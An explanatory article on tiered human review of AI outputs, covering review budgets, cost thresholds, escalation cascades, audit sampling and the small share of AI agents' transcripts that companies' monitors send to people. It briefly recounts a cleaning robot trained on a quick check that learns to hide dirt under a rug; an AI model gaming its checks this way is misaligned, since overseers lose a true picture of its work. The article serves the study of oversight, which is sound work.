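# Tiered human review of AI-generated outputs

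## What tiered review is and why volume leads to it

Tiered human review is a way of releasing AI-generated work, such as code changes, security reports, database entries or mathematical proofs, when there is more of it than qualified people can read. Whoever is responsible for the work splits the outputs into two tiers. Experts examine each output in the reviewed tier individually. Outputs in the unreviewed tier are released without this examination, even if they have passed automatic checks. The review budget is the number of outputs the experts can review, or the hours they can spend reviewing, in a given period.

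Many outputs that no person reviews still pass an automatic check before they reach users. The check may be a fixed test, such as whether a program runs, or an automated judge, which is a model that scores or approves another model's outputs. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a judge of this kind. Claude, the company's own model, reviews every proposed change to Anthropic's code before the change goes in. When Anthropic tried this reviewer on past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website. An automatic check can also pass doubtful outputs to a human reviewer, which is called escalation.

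Another route is inference, in which an expert reviews one output, the seed, and software uses it to copy or predict the content or status of similar outputs, called inferred outputs. Protein databases have done this for decades. Some outputs are released with no check, usually because nobody has time and occasionally because the recipient prefers to receive them unchecked.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) shows how the tiers look in practice. The company had its model Claude Mythos Preview search more than 1,000 open-source software projects for security flaws. By late May the model had produced 23,019 candidate flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic's own staff, had examined 1,752 of those. They found 1,587 to be real (90.6%) and confirmed 1,094 as high or critical (62.4%). Anthropic applied the second percentage to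 all 6,202 and projected nearly 3,900 serious flaws, most of which no person had yet examined. Another 1,129 reports went unvetted to the software's maintainers, at their request. The projection is accurate only if the examined flaws are representative of the rest. VulnCheck, a security company, later also questioned the share of examined flaws reported as real (by then 91.4%), because Anthropic's public ledger listed more withdrawn or duplicate findings than fixed ones.

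### 100,000 outputs and 5,000 reviews

Suppose a system produces 100,000 outputs, 3,000 of them are wrong, and the experts can review 5,000 of the outputs. Nobody knows how many outputs are wrong or which ones they are.

Suppose experts review 5,000 of 100,000 outputs, chosen at random, and correct every wrong output they review. If 3% of all outputs are wrong, the experts will correct about 150, and about 2,850 wrong outputs will go out among the 95,000 that were not reviewed. The error rate in the unreviewed tier is about 3%, the same as it would be without any review.

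More generally, let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong at the start, *b* the share that experts review at random, and *s* the share of errors they recognise when they see them. After review and correction, the share still wrong is

*e* × (1 − *b* × *s*).

With *e* = 0.03, *b* = 0.05 and *s* = 1, this comes to 0.0285. The reviewers are already perfect, so more training cannot lower the figure. The organisation would need 50,000 reviews, ten times its budget, to remove half of the errors by random review.

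A false alarm is a correct output that a check or a reviewer marks as wrong. When most outputs are correct, there can be many false alarms even if a check is rarely mistaken. An automatic check that wrongly flags 5% of the 97,000 correct outputs raises 4,850 false alarms, nearly enough to fill the review budget. A missed error is a wrong output that a check or a reviewer passes. If the experts overlook one error in five, they miss 30 of the 150 in their random selection. The residual error rate is the share of released outputs that are still wrong after all review, which is 2.85% in the random plan with perfect experts.

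### How output outgrew reading

A review budget of 5% may reflect volume rather than bad planning. In most of the documented cases, reviewers did not become scarcer, but output became much faster to produce and no faster to read. Tate and Yang's *‘Like drinking from a firehose’* describes an office example from a panel discussion with people in industry. Someone with a text generator can produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, and the expert who must answer for it then spends hours on it. By their account, the author of a draft used to do about 80% of the work and the reviewer 20%, but the reviewer now does more than 80% and sometimes "let[s] it go". This evidence is anecdotal, and the percentages are impressions.

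GitHub, which hosts much of the world's code, received about one billion commits (saved changes to code) in 2025, or about 19 million a week. By mid-2026 it was receiving 275 million a week, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. At Anthropic, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity and are a poor guide to quality. But they are a fairly good measure of how much there is to read.

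*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software firm whose chief technology officer told his engineers in June 2025 to double their output within twelve months with the help of AI. The firm measured output by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reads before anyone merges it into the shared version. The paper uses records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In the tenth month after the announcement, pull requests per active developer reached 2.09 times their earlier level.

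| Measure | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with an automated review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

AI tools account for only part of the doubling. When He and colleagues compared each developer with others at the company in the same month, their main estimate of the effect was a 1.46-fold increase. That estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them. Whatever the cause, each reviewer faced about twice as many pull requests, because the company's total grew 3.1-fold while the pool of reviewers grew 1.5-fold. The median length of a change also rose from 35 lines to 61.

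Before volume rose, one in ten pull requests that got a human review with comments took longer than about 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold climbed to about 114 hours and was still near 73 in 2026. The company's overall figures recovered because a growing share of changes skipped this queue and went through AI review or automatic approval, not because people reviewed faster. The company, where a person used to look at nearly every change, had developed a tier without human review, mostly by rerouting changes this way.

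Science has gone through something similar. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites an analysis of more than two million preprints in which authors who adopted language models increased their output by 23.7% to 89.3%, depending on field and background. The preprint server arXiv responded in 2026 by limiting each submitter to two submissions a month, which reduces the volume to review instead of increasing the load on reviewers. Reviewers handed some of the reading to AI. By one estimate, 21% of the reviews submitted to ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference, were written entirely by AI. *Flow-by-Flow* argues that review becomes a formality once volume persistently exceeds capacity.

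The widest gap on record between output and human review is inside the AI companies. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) compiled figures that the companies had published voluntarily. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI agents' work each week, and people read about 50 of them, chosen after further automatic filtering and summarising. The made-up case had the same number of outputs but 5,000 reviews. Only one or two in every thousand transcripts are flagged, from which Pistillo and colleagues infer that people review about 0.0001% of the agents' activity (one transcript in a million), or less. For OpenAI, they put the share of internal coding sessions escalated for review at 0.001% to 0.01%. These figures come from monitoring for harmful behaviour. The companies have published much less about how much of the agents'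 work people check for correctness.

### Why a flat revert rate proves little

The usual warning signs did not appear at He and colleagues' company. They describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell from 91% to 85%. The share of pull requests that were reverts, meaning changes that undo an earlier change, fell slightly. These figures alone are not enough to conclude that the human reviews had been superfluous.

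But a revert happens only when somebody notices a fault and decides to undo the change, so the revert rate depends on both how many changes are faulty and how many of the faults people notice. In the made-up case, if users notice one in three of the 3,000 wrong outputs, they withdraw 1,000, a revert rate of 1%. If the number of wrong outputs doubles to 6,000 while people look half as closely and notice one in six, they still withdraw 1,000, and the revert rate stays at 1% even though twice as many outputs are wrong. Nothing in He and colleagues' data shows that this happened, but written human comments did become about half as common, and when review declines like that, a flat revert rate is no longer good evidence of steady quality.

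He and colleagues estimate that, at the usage levels of April 2026, each developer produced 1.4 times as many reverts as before and 1.8 times as many pull requests overall, so reverts made up a smaller share of pull requests even though their number rose. Bug fixes rose to 2.6 times their earlier level, but without the company's issue tracker they could not tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old faults or with faults in the new code.

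He and colleagues also looked for signs that weak review had let bad AI-written code through. Its authors should soon have had to repair such code, so the study counted bug fixes that the same author opened in the same part of the codebase within a week. Fixes were more frequent after AI-labelled changes, but so were new features, by almost the same margin; the difference was 0.3 percentage points, well within chance. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, which is all He and colleagues claim. The test would miss faults that surface after months and code that works today but is hard to maintain. The changes that received the company's AI label may also have been safer to begin with. The merge rate measures how often changes pass review, and review itself had become more automatic.

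### Scalable oversight

AI safety researchers study the wider problem under the name scalable oversight, which covers methods meant to keep human supervision of AI reliable when people cannot check all of its work, or cannot check it unaided. The term comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which took much of its treatment of the problem from an earlier informal essay by one of its authors. The paper focuses on cases where a designer knows how to judge a system's behaviour but lacks the resources to do so often.

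In 2016, Amodei and colleagues gave the example of a robot that cleans an office. The best measure of its work would be how happy the user is after inspecting the result for a few hours, but no one can do that for every training run. The designer therefore uses a quicker check, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor, and a robot trained on that check may learn to push the dirt under the rug. Amodei and colleagues proposed studying a setting in which the robot receives its true score on only a small fraction of its attempts, though the designer still cares about all of them. The scored attempts could be chosen at random, or the robot could request scores where they would teach it most. They warned of bad extrapolation from limited samples. Tiered review is nearly the same arrangement with expert reviews in place of the true scores, except that the reviews are used to decide what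 to release rather than to train a system.

The meaning of "scalable oversight" has since shifted. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) defined it as the supervision of systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires, and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses it in much the same way. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) includes both the expense of frequent human evaluation and the difficulty of evaluating complex behaviour at all. These problems call for different remedies. Experts need help understanding proofs they cannot follow, but if they could follow any of 100,000 proofs and have time for only 5,000, they need a good way to choose which ones to check.

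Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that reviewers run short of time long before they run short of understanding. They also say they know of no literature on scaling human oversight to large volumes of AI output. The experience of He and colleagues' company fits the first claim, since its engineers could presumably read the code but had too much of it to review. The second claim holds, at most, for research on AI, because the problem is considerably older in other fields.

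Someone with 100,000 outputs and 5,000 expert reviews has to decide which outputs the experts should see, since choosing at random removes so few errors. They also need to work out what they can know about the 95,000 outputs that no expert reads. Random selection is useful here because it can provide an audit sample, a set of outputs taken from the unreviewed tier and reviewed to estimate its error rate. Finally, they need to know how errors spread between the tiers. An expert's mistake about an ordinary output affects only that output, while a mistake about a seed affects everything that software infers from it. Whether anyone can later trace the damage depends on provenance, the record of which seed each output came from and who or what checked it.

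## Deciding which outputs the experts review

Experts find few errors when they review outputs at random. If each output has a score that estimates how likely it is to be wrong, they can start with the outputs that have the highest scores. How far down the list they should go depends on the costs of a review and of a missed error.

### The cost rule

The standard rule comes from work on machines that read printed characters and can either name a character or reject it as too uncertain. Chow (1957) gave weights to errors, rejections and correct readings, and looked for the system with the lowest expected loss.

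For review, let *p* be the probability that an output is wrong, *L* the cost of an error that reaches users, *c* the cost of one review, and *r* the share of errors that the reviewer catches. Releasing the output without review costs *pL* on average. Reviewing it costs *c*, plus *p*(1 − *r*)*L* for the errors the reviewer overlooks. Review is the cheaper choice when *c* + *p*(1 − *r*)*L* is less than *pL*, which simplifies to

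*p* > *c* / (*rL*).

Suppose a review costs 10, a missed error costs 200, and reviewers catch 80% of errors. A review is then worth its cost when the chance of an error is above 10 / (0.8 × 200), or 6.25%. If an output has a 10% chance of being wrong, reviewing it saves 16 on average, which is more than the review costs. At 3%, the average in the running example, a review saves 4.80, which is less than it costs. Reviewing outputs at random therefore loses money at these prices, except where the reviews serve as an audit sample.

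The threshold rises if reviewers also introduce errors into correct outputs. If they wrongly change 2% of the correct outputs they see, and each such mistake also costs 200, the threshold goes from 6.25% to about 8.5%.

To apply the rule, the program needs to estimate only which side of the threshold *p* falls on, not its exact value. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a yes-or-no question where passing a case on is a fifth as bad as a wrong answer. The program should answer "yes" itself whenever the probability of "yes" is above 80%, whether that probability is 88% or 96%.

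An organisation with a fixed review budget may be unable to review every output above the threshold. It should still review the outputs with the least certain results. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) shows that this is the best policy for classification. The organisation would choose the same outputs under some fixed cost per review, so its budget implies such a cost. If the experts have time for 5,000 outputs and the last one they review has a 10% chance of being wrong, the organisation is acting as though a review cost 16. A review actually costs 10, so the organisation should pay for more reviews.

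In 1970 Chow added a result that shows how quickly further reviews become less useful. On the curve relating errors to rejections, the slope at any point equals the rejection threshold there, as *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) explains. Applied to review, this means that if the last output reviewed had a 10% chance of being wrong, experts will find at most about ten errors in the next hundred outputs they review, and fewer in each hundred after that.

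### What a ranking gains

Suppose a score puts 60% of the errors in the running example among the 5,000 outputs it ranks as most doubtful. The experts then see 1,800 errors instead of 150. The other 1,200 are among the 95,000 outputs that no expert reads, which therefore have an error rate of 1.26%. If the experts catch 80% of the errors they see, they miss 360, and 1,560 errors remain overall.

| How the 5,000 outputs are chosen | Errors the experts see | Errors they correct | Errors released | Residual error rate |
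|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 150 | 120 | 2,880 | 2.88% |
| By the score | 1,800 | 1,440 | 1,560 | 1.56% |

If outputs were chosen for review at random, correcting as many errors would take 60,000 reviews. After ranking, the average error rate in the unreviewed tier is well below the 6.25% threshold, so reviewing more of that tier is worthwhile only if the score can still identify its doubtful outputs.

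Machine-learning researchers study the same choice under the name selective prediction, in which a model answers some cases and abstains on the rest. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Lowering the confidence required for an answer raises coverage and usually the error rate too. In the running example, the unreviewed tier has 95% coverage and a selective risk of 1.26%.

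*Learning When to Say "I Don't Know"* (2022) describes setting the balance either by fixing the required accuracy and maximising coverage or by fixing the coverage and maximising accuracy. An organisation that can afford 5,000 reviews has fixed its coverage and has to accept the resulting error rate. If a customer insisted that at most 1% of the unreviewed outputs be wrong, the organisation would have to increase its budget by an amount that depends on how often the outputs just below the cut are wrong. About 2,800 more reviews would be enough if one in ten of those outputs is wrong, and about 6,250 if one in twenty is.

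With a fixed review budget, the score only has to rank outputs correctly. A cost threshold or an accuracy target also requires accurate probabilities, and *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) says that knowing these exactly is impossible in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class of case. For instance, if a score is too optimistic about outputs containing arithmetic, those outputs need a stricter threshold than the rest. Setting that threshold requires enough reviewed outputs containing arithmetic to estimate how far off the score is.

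### Where the reviewer is weak

The calculation so far treats *r* as one number, but reviewers catch some kinds of error far more easily than others, so reviewing a riskier output can be a worse use of an expert's time. Suppose one output has a 30% chance of being wrong, but its likely error is subtle and reviewers would catch it only one time in ten. Reviewing it saves 0.3 × 0.1 × 200, or 6, which is less than the review costs. Another output has only a 10% chance of being wrong, but reviewers would catch nine in ten such errors, so reviewing it saves 0.1 × 0.9 × 200, or 18.

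In research on learning to defer, the system estimates how well the expert and the model would each do on a case, and passes on the cases where it expects the expert to do better. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites work on this method from 2018 onwards, including a version that limits each expert's workload. The method needs data on the experts' own mistakes for each kind of case, which an organisation doesn't have if it treats its experts' verdicts as the truth.

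### Ranking by what review can change

Park and colleagues apply similar reasoning to answers that a language model has already written and that users will see unless someone intervenes. They score each answer by multiplying its risk of being wrong by how easily a reviewer could fix it and how serious the error would be, then dividing by the cost of the review. This score is close to the ratio in the cost rule, under which experts review an output when *prL* / *c* is greater than 1. Under a fixed budget, the same ratio sets the order of the queue. When costs differ between outputs, working down that order approximates the best selection well but does not always achieve it.

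They measure the result in two ways. The Wrong-Answer Exposure Ratio is the share of wrong answers that nobody reviews, which is 0.40 in the running example. Post-repair residual exposure is the share still wrong after review. A reviewed error counts as repaired only if a fixed rule can derive the correction from the evidence; otherwise it still counts as exposed.

The benchmark consists of 720 answers built from two public datasets, one of questions about financial reports and one of scientific claims. Park and colleagues planted errors in half of the answers, and the other half are correct. Reviewers can see 20% of the answers, or 144, so even a perfect ranking leaves 60% of the 360 wrong answers unreviewed.

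| Ranking | Wrong answers not reviewed | Wrong answers not repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.800 | 0.911 |
| By risk of being wrong | 0.605 | 0.881 |
| By review value | 0.600 | 0.716 |
| Best possible for repairs | 0.600 | 0.600 |

The two practical rankings find almost the same number of wrong answers, but ranking by review value finds about 102 repairable errors, compared with about 43 when ranking by risk. Both use the same estimate of risk, so the gain does not come from better error detection.

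But much of this result follows from how the benchmark works. Park and colleagues set the ease of repair by hand for five types of error, and the error type also largely determines whether a repair counts.

| Type of error | Assumed ease of repair | Assumed severity | Repairable in the benchmark | Left unreviewed by review value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed number | 1.00 | 1 | 60 of 60 | 7% |
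| Reversed direction | 0.81 | 1 | 60 of 60 | 50% |
| Unsupported addition | 0.42 | 2 | 32 of 60 | 78% |
| Wrong conclusion | 0.20 | 3 | 0 of 120 | 63% |
| Overstated scope | 0.09 | 2 | 0 of 60 | 100% |

Raising the assumed values by a fixed 0.2 eliminated the advantage (0.888 against 0.881 for ranking by risk). With random changes of up to 0.3, the advantage remained in 84% of trials. It also remained when the share of wrong answers was lowered from half to 5%, which is closer to the running example. No human reviewers took part, and every review had the same cost.

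The last column of the table of error types shows a drawback that matters more in practice. Ranking by review value sends reviewers none of the 60 answers that overstate their scope, because such errors are hard to repair, so all 60 reach users. When Park and colleagues weighted the unreviewed errors by severity, ranking by review value left more harm in place than ranking by risk (0.668 against 0.549). They acknowledge that this results from favouring errors that a reviewer can repair.

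Whether that drawback is acceptable depends on what reviewers are allowed to do. If they can only correct answers, time spent on an error they cannot fix is largely wasted. If they can also withhold an answer, as a company can decline to merge a code change, finding the error is enough to protect the user. The two rankings are then almost equally good on this benchmark, and ranking by risk and severity makes more sense. The general argument holds in both cases, as long as "what review can change" includes stopping a release.

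### Escalation with a statistical guarantee

An organisation could also let an automated judge decide the cases where it is reliable and escalate the others. The difficulty is choosing the confidence level at which to trust the judge. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) gives a procedure for choosing it, tested on a task where a language model picks the better of two texts, with the aim of matching human preferences.

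The procedure starts with a calibration set, typically 500 cases in which people have already stated their preferences. The judge gives a verdict and a confidence for each. The procedure first sets a very high confidence threshold, such as 0.999, and counts how often the judge disagrees with people on the cases above it. It uses that count to calculate an upper limit on the true rate of disagreement, allowing for the chance that the sample understates it. It then lowers the threshold in steps and keeps the last one before the upper limit exceeds the target rate.

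Suppose the target is at most 10% disagreement, and 200 calibration cases lie above some threshold. If the judge disagrees with people on 12 of them, the upper limit on the disagreement rate at 90% confidence is just under 9%, so the threshold passes. With 16 disagreements, the observed rate is 8%, still below the target, but the upper limit is about 11%, so the threshold fails.

With a chosen probability (90% in the experiments), the judge is guaranteed to agree with people at least at the target rate on the new cases it accepts. Jung and colleagues arrange several judges in a cascade so that more cases are accepted. A small, cheap model goes first, a stronger one takes the cases where the first model's confidence is too low, and the system abstains if the strongest model's confidence is also too low. In tiered review, people would judge the cases on which the system abstains.

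They ran the procedure on a set of summaries 1,000 times, with a different random calibration set each time and a target of 90% agreement.

| Method | Share of cases judged | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 judges everything | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4 judges when its confidence is at least 90% | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4, threshold set by observed disagreement alone | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Cascade with the guarantee | 55.7% | 90.8% |

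A threshold set by observed disagreement missed the target in more than half of the runs. Adding a safety margin reduced the share of cases the cascade judged by only two percentage points, and the cascade then met the target about as often as guaranteed.

On chatbot conversations, GPT-4 alone agreed with people 77.8% of the time. With a target of 80%, the cascade reached 80.2% on the 77.6% of cases it judged, at about a fifth of the cost of using GPT-4 throughout. Savings depend on the settings. Jung and colleagues usually estimate confidence by prompting the judge several times, each time with examples of different annotators' preferences, and checking whether the verdicts agree. With five such prompts and a target of 85%, the cascade cost 2.8 times as much as a single pass with GPT-4. With one prompt it cost about two thirds as much and judged nearly as many cases. The judges are old models,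 but the procedure works with any judge that produces a usable confidence estimate.

Even with a guarantee of this kind, the judge may leave more outputs than the reviewers can handle. If it accepted 55.7% of 100,000 outputs, 44,300 would be left for reviewers who can check 5,000. The organisation would have to accept more disagreement, find a better judge or leave some of the outputs unreviewed.

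The guarantee also concerns agreement with people, which differs from correctness where people are often wrong. It applies to the accepted cases as a group, so a 90% target would allow the judge to disagree with people every time on one kind of case, if that kind made up less than a tenth of the accepted cases. It also assumes that new cases resemble the calibration set. Jung and colleagues tested this assumption by calibrating on answers from some chatbots and judging answers from others, and agreement still met the target in more than 90% of runs. A change of subject or a new type of error would be a harder test.

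### When a cheap first screen pays

A screen uses resources for every output it examines and creates work for the reviewers. *Jev-LiteMAS* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) calculates the tradeoff for a system in which a small model checks intermediate work and passes doubtful pieces to a larger one. The same calculation applies when the second reviewer is a person.

With *e* again the share of outputs that are wrong, let *d* be the share of those that the screen flags, and *f* the share of correct outputs that it flags by mistake. The share of outputs escalated is

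*g* = *ed* + (1 − *e*)*f*.

Screening first is cheaper than reviewing everything if the screen's cost per output is less than (1 − *g*) times the cost of a review. In the running example, a screen that flags 90% of wrong outputs and 5% of correct ones escalates 7,550 outputs, of which 2,700 are wrong. If a review costs 10, this screen saves money as long as it costs less than about 9.25 per output.

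This condition is easy to meet, especially for a screen that never flags anything. It also compares the screen with a full review that nobody could afford. It is more useful to compare the screen with releasing everything unreviewed. If experts review all 7,550 flagged outputs and catch 80% of the errors, they prevent losses of 4.32 per output produced, and their time costs about 0.76. The screen is worth using if it costs less than about 3.57 per output. If experts can review only 5,000 of the flagged outputs, this limit falls to about 2.36.

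In that last case, the experts see about 1,790 errors, or 60% of the total. The score assumed earlier is therefore about as good as a screen that catches 90% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of correct outputs. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) recommends converting a monitor's error rates into the expected number of cases for human review before using the monitor.

A low false-alarm rate can also mislead, because the screen may still miss many errors. Wang and colleagues planted errors in the work of AI agents and compared several screens on 150 mathematics problems and 150 coding problems. A small general-purpose language model flagged none of the clean mathematics cases and under 1% of the clean coding cases, but it missed 39% of the planted errors in mathematics and 55% in coding. Jev, a model built to return choices instead of text, raised false alarms on 4% of clean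 cases in mathematics and 7% in coding, and missed only 5% and 9% of the planted errors. Final accuracy on the mathematics problems with planted errors was 69% with the small model as the screen and 94% with Jev.

The better detector has less of an advantage when the review budget is tight. If both screens had their coding error rates in the running example, Jev would flag about 9,200 outputs, and experts who reviewed 5,000 of these at random would see about 1,490 errors. The small model would flag about 2,000 outputs, so the experts could review all of them plus about 3,000 random unflagged outputs, and would see about 1,390 errors. Planted errors may be easier or harder to detect than natural ones, so these numbers are only an illustration. But they suggest that a good detector needs to rank its flags if the experts cannot review them all.

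### Errors that look safe

All of these methods depend on a score, so an output that is wrong but scores as safe goes to the unreviewed tier. Suppose an output has a 30% chance of being wrong, but its score implies 1%. Under the cost rule, a review costing 10 appears to save only 1.60, so the output is not reviewed, even though a review would save 48. More skilled reviewers or a more precise threshold would not help, because the error is in *p*.

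How common this is depends on where the score comes from, and a model's confidence in its own work is a poor source. In the benchmark of Park and colleagues, ranking answers by self-reported confidence and reviewing 20% of them left 79.3% of the wrong answers unreviewed, compared with 80.0% under random selection. In a smaller trial with a language model as the verifier, confidence left 76.0% unreviewed, compared with 80.3% for random selection and 64.0% for the verifier's own assessment. Both trials used planted errors, and confidence may be more informative about mistakes that a model makes by itself.

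Jung and colleagues measured the problem on real model judgments. One of their measures is the chance that, in a pair of one correct and one wrong verdict, the correct one gets the higher confidence, where 50% is no better than chance. For GPT-4's own probabilities, it was 64% on one set of chatbot answers. For Mistral-7B, a much smaller model, it was 46%, so its wrong verdicts tended to be the more confident ones. Using several simulated annotators raised the figures to 72% and 63%, but a wrong GPT-4 verdict would still get the higher confidence in more than a quarter of such pairs.

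The calibration set contains some confident errors, so the calibration step can count them and limit how many get through, but it cannot identify them in new work. Annotators disagreed more on the cases where the system abstained, with an average of 82% siding with the majority, compared with 90% on the cases it judged. Escalation of this kind sends people the debatable cases but misses outputs that the judge rates as plausible and an expert would see are plainly wrong.

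A larger budget helps little once the score can no longer separate errors from correct outputs among those that remain. If the 1,200 errors below the cut in the running example are spread evenly, another 5,000 reviews would include only about 63 of them. Each of those outputs has a 1.26% chance of being wrong, far below the 6.25% threshold, so they would not qualify for review under the cost rule even though they contain 40% of all the errors.

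A score based on different evidence is a more promising remedy. In the benchmark of Park and colleagues, checking answers against their sources left 60.5% of the wrong answers unreviewed, close to the minimum of 60%, while relying on the model's self-confidence left 79.3% unreviewed. However, the benchmark's errors were planted contradictions with a known source, which this check is unusually well suited to catch, and many outputs have no source to compare with. A second model can provide another opinion, but it may miss the same errors as the first.

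An audit sample can show how many errors the score misses. Jarmak recommends sampling the unflagged cases regularly and including the kinds on which the monitor is likely to fail. These reviews use part of the same review budget. If the experts in the running example make room for them by skipping the last 500 outputs on their ranked list, and one in ten of those outputs is wrong, they see about 50 fewer of the listed errors and correct about 40 fewer.

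## What a reviewed sample shows about the unreviewed rest

When a score determines which outputs the experts review, their findings apply only to those outputs. In the running example, 36% of the reviewed outputs are wrong, compared with 1.26% of the other 95,000. Applying the first rate to the unreviewed tier would give an estimate of 34,200 errors there, when the actual number is about 1,200.

Changes in the experts' findings are also hard to interpret. Suppose the share of reviewed outputs they find wrong rises from 36% to 48% next month. The score may have improved, so that the experts see 2,400 of the 3,000 errors and 600 remain in the unreviewed tier. Or the generator may have got worse and made 4,000 errors, of which the unchanged score still finds 60%, so that the experts see 2,400 and 1,600 go out unread. The experts' results are the same in both cases, so they need an audit sample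 to tell which one occurred.

### Reading an audit sample

If experts audit 300 unreviewed outputs and find no errors, the upper limit on the tier's error rate is roughly 1% at 95% confidence. If 1% of the tier were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct outputs would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%, and at higher error rates it would be smaller. At that 1% limit, a tier of 95,000 outputs would contain about 950 errors.

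Statisticians call the shortcut the rule of three. If a sample contains no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3 divided by the number of outputs sampled. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, recommend the rule to lawyers who use software to sort documents, and point out that such a limit is often more useful than a single best estimate. Three of the five authors work at Relativity, which sells such software.

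If the experts audit 400 outputs and find 5 errors, the best estimate of the error rate is 1.25%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.4% to 2.9%. A tier of 95,000 outputs could therefore contain about 400 to 2,750 errors. Halving the interval's width takes about four times as many reviews. With 20 errors in 1,600 audited outputs, the interval is still 0.8% to 1.9%, and the audit has used nearly a third of the review budget. The tier's size hardly affects these percentages, so a sample of 400 would give about the same interval for a tier of 9.5 million outputs.

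The arithmetic holds only if errors occur independently. If they cluster because software inferred many outputs from one bad seed, a sample of 400 leaves more uncertainty than these intervals show.

### Sampling by group and by batch

An organisation often knows which part of the unreviewed tier is riskier. It can then use stratified sampling, which splits the tier into groups and draws a separate random sample from each. Suppose 10,000 of the unreviewed outputs rank just below the cutoff for review and 6% of them are wrong, while about 0.7% of the other 85,000 are wrong. Each group then contains about 600 errors.

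A plain random sample of 1,000 would include about 105 outputs from the smaller group. The most precise design takes 250 from it, because larger groups and groups whose outputs vary more need more reviews. The experts would find about 15 errors in those 250 outputs and about 5 in the remaining 750. The organisation must then weight each group's error rate by the group's size, which gives 1.26% for the whole tier. If it instead divided the total of about 20 errors by the 1,000 reviews, it would report 2%.

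In this example, a stratified sample of 1,000 reviews is as informative as a plain random sample of 1,250. It also gives a separate rate for the outputs just below the cut. That rate is 6%, close to the 6.25% at which a review becomes worthwhile. Ahmadia and colleagues still recommend plain random samples for most cases, saying that stratifying complicates both the design and the analysis.

Sometimes an organisation needs to decide whether to release a batch more than it needs to estimate the batch's error rate. Manufacturers have long used acceptance sampling to decide whether to take a delivery of parts. They fix in advance how many items to inspect and how many defects to tolerate, and they reject the delivery if they find more. An organisation reviewing AI outputs might want to hold back batches in which 1% of outputs are wrong and release batches in which 0.1% are.

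| Plan | Chance of releasing a batch with 1% errors | Chance of releasing a batch with 0.1% errors |
|---|---|---|
| Audit 300, tolerate no errors | 5% | 74% |
| Audit 800, tolerate up to 3 errors | 4% | 99% |

Both plans stop nearly all bad batches, but the plan with the smaller sample also stops a quarter of the good ones. The organisation has to decide beforehand what happens to a batch that fails, such as a full review or a fresh run of the generator. If a team could instead draw another 300 outputs after each failure, up to five samples in all, a batch with 1% errors would pass 22% of the time.

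### Adding an automated judge to the audit

An automated judge can score all 95,000 unreviewed outputs, but its average is only as good as its verdicts. The audit sample contains few outputs, but with expert verdicts. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two. Their estimate of an error rate is

The estimated share of wrong outputs in a tier is the share the judge flags in the whole tier, plus the share experts find wrong in the audit sample, minus the share the judge flags in that sample.

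Suppose the judge flags 2.0% of the whole tier. In an audit sample of 1,000 outputs, it flags 22 (2.2%), while the experts find 15 to be wrong (1.5%). The judge therefore overstates the error rate by about 0.7 percentage points, and the corrected estimate for the tier is 2.0% + (1.5% − 2.2%) = 1.3%.

The correction removes the judge's bias on average, whatever kind of model the judge is. Survey statisticians have long used the same formula, which they call the difference estimator, as Angelopoulos and colleagues acknowledge. *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) tested the method independently and found that its 95% intervals contain the true value as often as they should. Intervals computed by treating a model's predictions as real measurements did not, except under very strong assumptions.

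The more often the judge disagrees with the experts, the less precision it adds. Suppose it flags 12 of the 15 outputs that the experts find wrong, but also flags 10 correct ones. The margin of error then shrinks only from 0.75 to 0.71 percentage points, because each disagreement adds noise to the correction. A poor judge can even make the interval wider than the one from expert reviews alone. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos et al., 2023) solves this problem by, in effect, multiplying both of the judge's figures by a weight that adapts to the judge's quality and is close to zero for a useless judge.

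| Estimate from the same 1,000 audited outputs | Error rate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Experts alone | 1.5% | ±0.75 points |
| With the judge at full weight | 1.3% | ±0.71 points |
| With the judge at its best weight, 0.54 | 1.4% | ±0.57 points |

If the judge's verdicts are given the best weight and the tier is much larger than the sample, each expert review is as informative as 1/(1 − ρ²) expert reviews without the judge, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts'. Here ρ is about 0.65, so the 1,000 audited outputs are about as informative as 1,750 would be without the judge.

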